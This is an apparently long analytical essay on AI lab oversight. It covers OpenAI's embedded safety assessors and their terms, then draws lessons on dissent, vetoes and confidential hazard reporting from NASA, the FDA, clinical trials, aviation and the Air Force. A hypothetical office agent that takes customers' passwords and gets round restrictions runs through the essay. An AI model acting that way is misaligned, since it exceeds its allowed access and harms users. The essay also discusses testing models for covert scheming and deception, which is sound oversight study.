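After details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the access of an employee. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September 2026, and the company published principles for the work ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether its safety cases hold up, whether its teams followed the conditions in them, and whether its training rewards deception. Labs would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes the findings. That makes sense for a security flaw, but if the finding is that a safety case is badly argued, the delay mainly gives the lab time to prepare its answer.

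OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The company Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after six people have spent four months at OpenAI |
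| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings as the work goes on, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that existing tests missed | Not settled in the outline of the work that OpenAI gave |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, after a six-week pilot, covering released models only |

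The rules on talking to staff matter most for candour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An embedded assessor has no launch to protect, so an employee with an uncertain worry, like the tester's about the office agent, might find it easier to tell the assessor than a product manager. But under Apollo's terms, the employer would know about the conversation before the employee could explain the worry.

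Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations are valuable because staff "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

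*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from employees who are wrong or have a grudge, but OpenAI can hardly confirm a hunch. Apollo would do better to use what employees say as clues about where to look for proof in the training records.

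The publication terms are more generous. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

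Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights, with one large exception. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, including any it can't publish.

Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. It first raises them with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if this fails. Outside testers have therefore gained something since 2022, when Labenz lost his place for talking to a board member, but how much depends on the directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, notes that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of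 the for-profit company, whose investors benefit from releases.

Transluce says plainly that its access under the pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was also complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

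Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises OpenAI, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but he welcomes it because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations. Employee-like access would also be dangerous, since six people with every password and chat log at a company like OpenAI would interest any foreign intelligence service. That could justify checking the assessors' backgrounds and devices, but it is a weaker reason for requiring them to tell OpenAI which employee wants to talk to them.

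The pilot is also only six weeks long, so OpenAI's staff could put off an awkward conversation until it ended. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### How independent are the outsiders?

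That plan for 2027 gives Transluce something to lose, because it will write its first report while negotiating for wider access, and under the current terms OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse. But outsiders couldn't tell if Transluce decided not to make an awkward request.

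For outside evaluators such as Transluce and METR, access to AI models matters more than fees. Transluce is accepting no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, as Bot Mutiny reports, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. Both organisations exist to study the most advanced AI models, which only a few companies have, so a group that turned down every payment could still find it hard to offend one of those companies.

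Repeat business therefore matters. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on methods to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026. In the pilot, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training gives models a reason to undermine their safeguards, which is close to the subject of their earlier joint work. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but a serious failure could reflect badly on methods it helped OpenAI test.

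Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire presumably values its independence, but it also knows that OpenAI, the company it is assessing, might make another offer.

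Personal ties are common in the field. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR before he joined Anthropic, whose risk reports METR now reviews. METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The effect of such ties is unclear, because a director who knows METR well might take its complaints more seriously. Few people can assess the most advanced models, and many of those who can have worked with each other, so a lab that insisted on assessors with no personal ties would probably get worse ones.

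*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction, first wait through a cooling-off period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its rules for the pilot. A waiting period makes it harder for an assessor to use a favorable report to get a job at the lab. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the auditing proposal. They have an interest in more auditing, but they also know where the current arrangements are weak.

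Even a fully independent assessor has to trust the company to be honest about what the assessor can't see. Before METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels, with higher levels taking less on trust. They place the best current practice in AI on the lowest level, and say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

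METR's history is the best evidence on whether assessors lose access by speaking frankly. METR said publicly that it had had too little time with o3, and OpenAI still brought it in to assess GPT-5 a few months later. It found Anthropic's February report poorly supported, and by August its staff were working inside the company. So far, METR does not seem to have lost access to either lab because of its criticism. But it is the best-known evaluator in the field, and dropping it would make news. A smaller group has less protection, and if a lab stopped inviting one after a harsh report, outsiders would probably never connect the two.

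## What happens when safety reviewers also hold part of the approval?

METR criticised Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 too late to affect the release. An evaluator with no power over a release can speak frankly without affecting the outcome. An organisation can instead give its safety reviewers a share of the approval decision, which ties risk discussion more closely to that decision.

A reviewer who only advises gives an opinion, which the decision-maker is free to ignore. A reviewer with a veto can block the decision-maker's plan but can't impose a different one. A reviewer who makes the decision can do both, and is accountable for the result.

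The economist Wouter Dessein compared advising with deciding in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), which builds on Crawford and Sobel's model. When the analyst with a bias of 0.1 towards launching only advised, the decider's expected squared error was about 0.031. If she lets him decide, he uses everything he knows and always lands exactly 0.1 below her ideal, so her squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. She does better by letting him decide, even though she knows he is biased, until his bias reaches about 0.29. At that point, she would do as well deciding herself with no report.

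Giving this analyst a veto would not help, because he wants the launch and would never block it. A veto helps only if the person who holds it is more cautious than the person who decides. Dessein's result also assumes that the adviser already knows the truth. But in a lab, the analyst learns about the office agent from the tester who saw it take a password. If he gains the power to decide, she may start softening what she tells him.

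How much a reviewer's veto helps therefore depends on why warnings fail. A veto can help when managers hear a warning and go ahead anyway. Separating risk discussion from deployment decisions can help when someone sees a hazard but keeps quiet, though neither measure helps when nobody has looked for the hazard.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest flight so far.

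NASA's managers disputed the evidence. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for a few minutes. In private, the most senior of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the other engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

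Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reversal to a schedule that had already slipped several times. Earlier shuttles had also returned safely with eroded seals, and each safe return made the next approval easier. The paper follows the sociologist Diane Vaughan in arguing that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

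The engineers' evidence was weak. Seals had also been damaged on a warm day, and the engineers' charts left out the flights with no damage. Statisticians later showed that including those flights made the effect of cold much clearer. Under the normal burden of proof, even a weak case against launching would have been enough reason to wait for a warmer day.

Thiokol had something close to a veto, since NASA would not launch over its objection. But the company's managers held that power, and NASA was their customer. The engineers, who understood the seals best, could only advise. They warned of the hazard, and their managers overruled them. The NASA managers on the call then did not pass the warning to the officials who made the final launch decision. A promise not to blame the engineers would have changed little, but letting them speak directly to those officials might have changed the decision.

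### Columbia and the right to dissent

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer wrote a strongly worded email but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had again expected engineers to prove danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. The accident involved all three kinds of failure: nobody saw the damage, one engineer held back his strongest warning, and managers set aside the requests they heard.

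The board wanted to give engineers more power through an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them" (quoted in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA staff by Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would also verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch, so people whose budget did not depend on flying would, in effect, have held a veto.

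NASA first gave technical "warrants" to people independent of its programmes, drawing on the navy's submarine safety programme. It later replaced this model with Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health, which have their own funding and chain of command. They rule on requests to depart from the technical standards they oversee, so they hold part of the approval. But NASA's governance handbook (2020, amended December 2023) leaves the project manager ultimately responsible for safety and success.

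Under the handbook, any employee can also challenge a decision through a process called Formal Dissent, and NASA forbids retaliation for doing so. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations, and present them jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who loses can appeal as far as the head of NASA. A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must explain the rejection to both the dissenter and the managers above.

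This guarantees a hearing without giving anyone a veto, and it puts the disagreement on record. But a dissent needs a clear rationale, "not … vague or unyielding opposition", which could exclude a hunch like the tester's after two odd sessions. Hyde and his co-presenters expect Technical Authorities to seek out people who disagree before anyone files a Formal Dissent. They also describe "churn", in which a dispute keeps distracting a project. They write that the most common form is a fight over a risk the programme has already accepted, where nobody has filed a Formal Dissent. Evidently, many NASA engineers disagree with a decision without using the procedure.

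POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases in which a channel led to change or serious reconsideration. Successes inside an agency might never become public, so this doesn't show that the channels fail, but an employee deciding whether to use one has little evidence that it will work.

In May 2026, NASA gave its associate administrator the additional role of chief engineer, saying this would ensure autonomy in critical engineering decisions (NASA, 2026). The handbook makes the associate administrator the agency's chief operating officer and places that post directly above the chief engineer in the chain of engineering authority. A dissenter overruled by the chief engineer would now face the same person at the next level of appeal, leaving only the administrator to hear the case. The reorganisation also made the mission directorates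 report directly to the administrator, which separates them somewhat from the new chief engineer. According to NASA, the agency's outside safety panel had already named technical authority as one of several connected problems in its annual report for 2025.

### Starliner

The Technical Authorities and the dissent procedure were in place when Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight with a crew in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four thrusters. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should come home in the capsule. NASA brought it back empty in September, and the two returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

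In February 2026, NASA published an independent investigation of the Starliner flight, based partly on 66 interviews with staff from senior managers to line engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that Starliner spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a scheduled launch. In a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, NASA's head Isaacman (2026) blamed more than thirty scheduled launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". He also wrote that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

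Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. The investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters would get hotter than their tested limits. So managers approved the flight knowing about the failures but not why they had happened. A safe reporting channel or a veto would not have supplied that explanation, but a reviewer with a veto could have blocked the flight until someone found it.

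During the flight, some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe before it could refuse to use it, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Boisjoly had described the same reversal 38 years earlier. Some interviewees saw the optimistic presentations by strong personalities at NASA and Boeing as lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling. Nobody published agendas for the main meetings, so people went to all of them in case one was decisive. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data. People outside Boeing and the NASA programme felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut stranding*.

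Yet NASA took the more cautious option. On the way down, another thruster failed, and the investigators concluded that losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. The capsule landed safely, so a crew would have survived this return. The astronauts had another way home, which probably helped NASA choose caution. Karnofsky wanted AI labs to have manageable responses of this kind.

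After the Starliner flight, NASA did not declare a mishap, even though the cost was a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category. Isaacman attributes this partly to concern for the programme's reputation, and notes that the programme at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, argued that declaring a mishap while Starliner was at the station would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return.

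Isaacman has some reason to be hard on NASA's previous leaders, and he has flown twice on the rival SpaceX capsule. But the investigators finished their work in November 2025, a month before he took office, according to the timeline in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The investigators also relied on people's memories of heated meetings, which are better evidence of how staff felt than of how slanted any one presentation was.

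### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have more power than NASA's Technical Authorities, because a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency aimed to act on most standard applications within a year (later ten months) and on urgent ones within six months. It could meet a deadline by approving the drug, turning it down or asking for more information.

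Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines (*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, looking at what happened once patients were taking them.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95 per cent confidence interval |
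|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. Harder applications may also take longer, so drugs approved near a deadline could already have been riskier. The comparison group partly addresses this concern because it includes drugs that took even longer and missed their deadlines.

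FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the study's dates were wrong and that they found no reliable association using the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that the pattern held. In 2012, Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. The original odds are therefore too uncertain to rely on, but the concern remains.

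If the pattern is real, giving reviewers the decision did not protect them from deadline pressure. The approval dates can't show whether they missed hazards or kept doubts to themselves. Some may have kept quiet, since 18 per cent of respondents to a government inspector's 2002 survey of FDA scientists reported pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations. But some side effects are so rare that they appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug, and candour at the FDA would not reveal them sooner.

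### Should the office that approved a drug judge its safety later?

In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Two months later David Graham, who worked in the FDA's drug-safety office, told a Senate committee that the agency had a conflict of interest. The office that had approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous, so acting on the danger could mean admitting its own mistake. Graham's office could only advise. He also said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx, but the agency's leaders disputed that claim.

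Two senators, Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd, proposed a separate centre to regulate drugs already on the market. Opponents feared that it would consider a drug's harms but not its benefits. The doctors who approve a drug know whom it helps, but an office that studies only harm gets no credit when patients stay well and no blame when others lose a useful treatment. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the centre would replace an adviser biased towards the drug with one biased against it.

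The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended in 2006 that the two offices share authority over safety measures after approval. The FDA kept both offices in the same centre and later promised them an equal voice. In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers to order new warnings and further studies, which addressed a different weakness. The FDA had needed more than a year of negotiation with Merck to get heart risks onto the Vioxx label, and making Graham's office more independent would not by itself have forced Merck to agree.

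An AI lab recreates the conflict Graham described if the group that approved the office agent also judges the first reports of the agent taking customers' passwords. Sharing authority would give a second group a say while still involving people who know why customers find the agent useful.

### Boards that see results before the sponsor

Medical trials use a different kind of separation, which withholds information from the people with the most at stake. In many trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the new drug. But somebody has to notice if the drug is killing people, so a data and safety monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians looks at the results while the trial is running.

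An independent statistician gives the board a report comparing the two groups. The board may first meet the sponsor to discuss recruitment and other matters that don't reveal which treatment is ahead. It then reviews the comparison in private and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The members usually agree beforehand on how large a difference would justify stopping, and they require a larger one early in the trial, when results are more likely to be due to chance. If the board recommends continuing, the sponsor learns little else.

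The board normally only advises, and the sponsor makes the formal decision. But a sponsor who hasn't seen the figures can't reinterpret them in the drug's favour, and would find it hard to justify continuing a trial that the board wanted to stop.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how much this can matter. Doctors were already prescribing drugs to calm irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasonably believing that this would prevent sudden death. In 1989 the trial's board found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the trial stopped giving them. No individual doctor could have seen this, because some patients with heart disease die with or without the drugs.

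Seeing the figures does not guarantee that reviewers will act, though. In an earlier Merck trial of Vioxx, the monitoring board noticed in late 1999 that more patients were having heart problems on Vioxx than on the older painkiller used for comparison. It let the trial continue and asked for a separate analysis of those problems. The difference was hard to interpret because the older drug might have been protecting patients' hearts.

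A lab could copy part of this arrangement in a trial of the office agent. Outside reviewers would agree in advance how many unauthorised uses of a password should end the trial, and they would not share the count with the managers planning the launch. Engineers need to see an AI model's failures to fix them, though, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. The reviewers could report each failure to the engineers, but still keep the total from the launch team and judge for themselves whether it was too high.

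### Who can stop a release at an AI lab?

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This gives a veto to people who don't run the product, but they are part-time directors who depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong. The disputes over the earlier Deployment Safety Board suggest that a committee can act only on the warnings it receives, so Transluce's right to approach the Safety and Security Committee directly may matter as much as the veto.

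The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI slowed down Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

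Ending the override would address the problem of leaders hearing warnings and ignoring them. Its value would depend on who sat in the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members, and they would have more reason to choose agreeable people if they could no longer overrule them. Staff might also become more guarded with the group if its decisions were final. OpenAI could end the override only for rejections, so that leaders could still block a model the group had cleared but could not release one it had rejected.

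Barkett and colleagues would also change the reporting line, giving safety staff authority to delay or halt a deployment outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to ship. Staff could file written objections, and someone would have to answer them in writing and pass them up a separate route, much as in NASA's Formal Dissent. They point to Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, so people with official power to approve worked for the company that wanted the approval. The regulator's managers also overruled their own engineers.

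The paper's case studies all ended in disaster, so they can show how warnings fail but not how often, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also argues that people calling for caution at AI labs now carry the burden of proof, as their counterparts did at NASA. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update fits that claim, but its decision in August 2026 to restrict its work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger fits less well.

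A more modest proposal is internal audit, in which employees or contractors check whether a company's controls work and report to its board. Schuett (2023) argues for this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of how the company makes decisions. Auditing the model can delay a release and requires scarce specialists. Auditing decision-making is cheaper and causes less delay, and it could cover release reviews, the routes for raising concerns and the use of overrides.

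Such an auditor would not vote on whether to deploy the office agent. She could interview the tester, find the note about the two sightings and check whether it appeared in the report that the executives read. If it did, she could ask what they had done about it. She could therefore tell whether a warning had failed to reach the executives or had been ignored, which outsiders have rarely managed to do at AI labs.

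Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that the quality of an audit depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. Audits may also come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who reviewed release decisions once a year could find that a lab had already shipped three more models under the same faulty procedure.

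## What happened when other industries kept hazard reports apart from enforcement and approval?

An internal auditor can trace the tester's note about the office agent only if the tester wrote one. Airlines, air forces and hospitals have struggled to get such notes because the person who knows most about a near miss often made a mistake during it. They usually respond by limiting who can use a report against its author.

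### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

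The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions. The FAA had withdrawn that scheme's immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. Some participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated their data.

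The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA, which does research on aviation as well as space, could not punish pilots and had nothing to lose from their reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Reports rose about tenfold, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites.

These two episodes suggest that immunity and an independent recipient both matter. Reports dwindled when the FAA took immunity away, and offering immunity wasn't enough while the FAA still received the reports itself. But other factors may have influenced this evidence. Pilots' and controllers' organisations began recommending the scheme to their members at about the time NASA took over, which may also have increased reporting, and the people who testified may have been biased because they wanted to keep the scheme.

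### From a report to an alert

One early report to NASA came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, and he had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to such a report now. The pilot files it online or by post, and two analysts with long aviation experience screen it within five working days. They send any report of a crime or an accident to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it. For an ordinary report, an analyst may call the pilot to clear up details. NASA then de-identifies the report, removing whatever would show who made it. It returns the strip bearing the pilot's name as a receipt,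 keeps no copy, and destroys the original report.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever could fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but can't order a repair. In 2023, NASA alerted Los Angeles airport to markings that pilots might misread. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. A reviewer checking only for compliance would have had no reason to ask for those changes.

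### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives pilots two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against them, except over crimes and accidents. The agency may still learn about a violation in another way, for instance from a controller. In that case it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, as long as four conditions hold:

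- The pilot broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still put the violation on record.

The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident once anybody had reported it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that more than a quarter of the blocked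 cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. They compromised on a waiver that covers only the person who reports.

Pilots kept filing reports under this narrower protection, so they evidently did not need blanket immunity. The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, with a total of over 2.3 million. Some of that growth must come from heavier air traffic and easier filing, and airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own schemes.

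### What the numbers cannot show

Nobody can work out an accident rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but this 39 per cent fall doesn't show that flying became safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Company schemes have the same difficulty. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), on a scheme for charter operators, describes a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June, and gives better safety and lower participation as possible reasons.

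NASA doesn't verify the reports, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 per cent of them reach the searchable database. The FAA advises against using the data to measure trends but considers it very effective for finding hazards. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. No one can know whether any of those alerts prevented a crash, and NASA admits the same about the scheme as a whole.

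A survey of randomly chosen pilots could come closer to a true rate, and NASA ran a large one separately from the reporting scheme. The survey reportedly found twice as many near misses, bird strikes and similar events as the FAA's statistics showed. Although NASA had no power to punish anyone, it refused to release the results until the Associated Press revealed their existence in 2007 and Congress held hearings, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot survey on safety* describes. It later published part of the data.

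### Two inquiries into one crash

When a military jet crashes, everyone on the base knows who flew and serviced it, so the US Air Force can't keep witnesses anonymous. Instead, it restricts how anyone can use their statements. It holds two separate inquiries into its most serious accidents, including any that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause at least $2.5 million in damage. A Safety Investigation Board takes about a month to establish the cause and recommend changes, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). An Accident Investigation Board then writes a public report, which lawyers and commanders can use in lawsuits and disciplinary cases.

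Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the safety board can promise a witness confidentiality only when the witness seems reluctant to talk. Commanders can't use a protected statement to discipline the witness or block a promotion. A witness who lies loses protection for the whole statement.

Suppose a mechanic tells the safety board that he skipped a check because his supervisor was rushing him. The safety board gives the legal board all its factual evidence, including the maintenance log and the broken part, but withholds the mechanic's statement and its own deliberations. The legal board can question the mechanic, but it can't find out what he told the safety board. The Air Force also bars an expert who advised the safety board from advising the legal board on the same accident.

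The safety board can also draw conclusions without meeting the heavy burden of proof that the Thiokol engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch. It presents these conclusions to the commander who convened it, so a confidential statement can still lead to changes in how the Air Force flies or repairs the aircraft.

Accident figures don't clearly show whether the arrangement works. The military's rate of serious accidents fell from about 4.3 per 100,000 flying hours in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety*. Defense One (2025) found from Pentagon data that the number of serious accidents rose by 55 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The services ran confidential safety investigations in both periods, so other causes must explain at least one of these changes. Civil investigators manage without this kind of secrecy. According to a U.S. Air Force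 pamphlet, witness statements to the National Transportation Safety Board are not privileged in this way, and the relevant parts become public.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the safety boards do good work. A critic in the 1990s alleged that a lack of independence and expertise had compromised as many as thirty of their inquiries. In November 2025, Senator Warren's office called the lack of transparency around accident reports a key failure. The following month, Defense One reported that Warren had secured a provision in the annual defence bill requiring the Pentagon to hand over three years of internal safety investigations.

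### More reports or less harm?

Medicine offers a better test, because researchers can measure harm from patients' records without relying on staff reports. A 2001 study of Danish hospital records found that treatment had injured patients in about 9 per cent of admissions. Denmark then passed a law, in force from January 2004, that requires hospital staff to report such injuries and near misses. Employers, health authorities and courts can't punish anyone for reporting, and hospitals must act on what they learn.

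Danish staff filed nearly 6,000 reports in the first year, and a decade later the total was well over 100,000 a year. Some of the increase came after 2010, when Denmark extended the duty to report to family doctors, pharmacies and local care services. The figures show that people will use a protected system, at least when the law requires it. They don't measure whether fewer patients came to harm, because a hospital whose staff become more candid will report more events even as it gets safer.

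Under the US Patient Safety Act of 2005, hospitals can choose to send reports and analyses to outside "patient safety organisations", and the law keeps this material confidential and largely out of court. This protection does not cover the patient's ordinary medical record. In 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 59 per cent of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with one of these organisations, and that nearly all of those hospitals considered the arrangement valuable.

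Reviewers for the same inspector general found that 27 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008, just before the first of these organisations opened, suffered some harm from their care. In October 2018 the figure was 25 per cent. That is little improvement for ten years, although many hospitals had not joined and nobody knows what would have happened without the law.

Another of the inspector general's findings helps explain the result. Hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harm that reviewers found in the 2008 records. Managers said staff had not thought of most of the rest as something to report. Confidentiality can encourage a nurse who is afraid to speak, but it does little to prompt a report from one who sees a patient's bedsore as a normal part of the job. A tester who has watched the office agent get round many small restrictions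 could come to see the password the same way.

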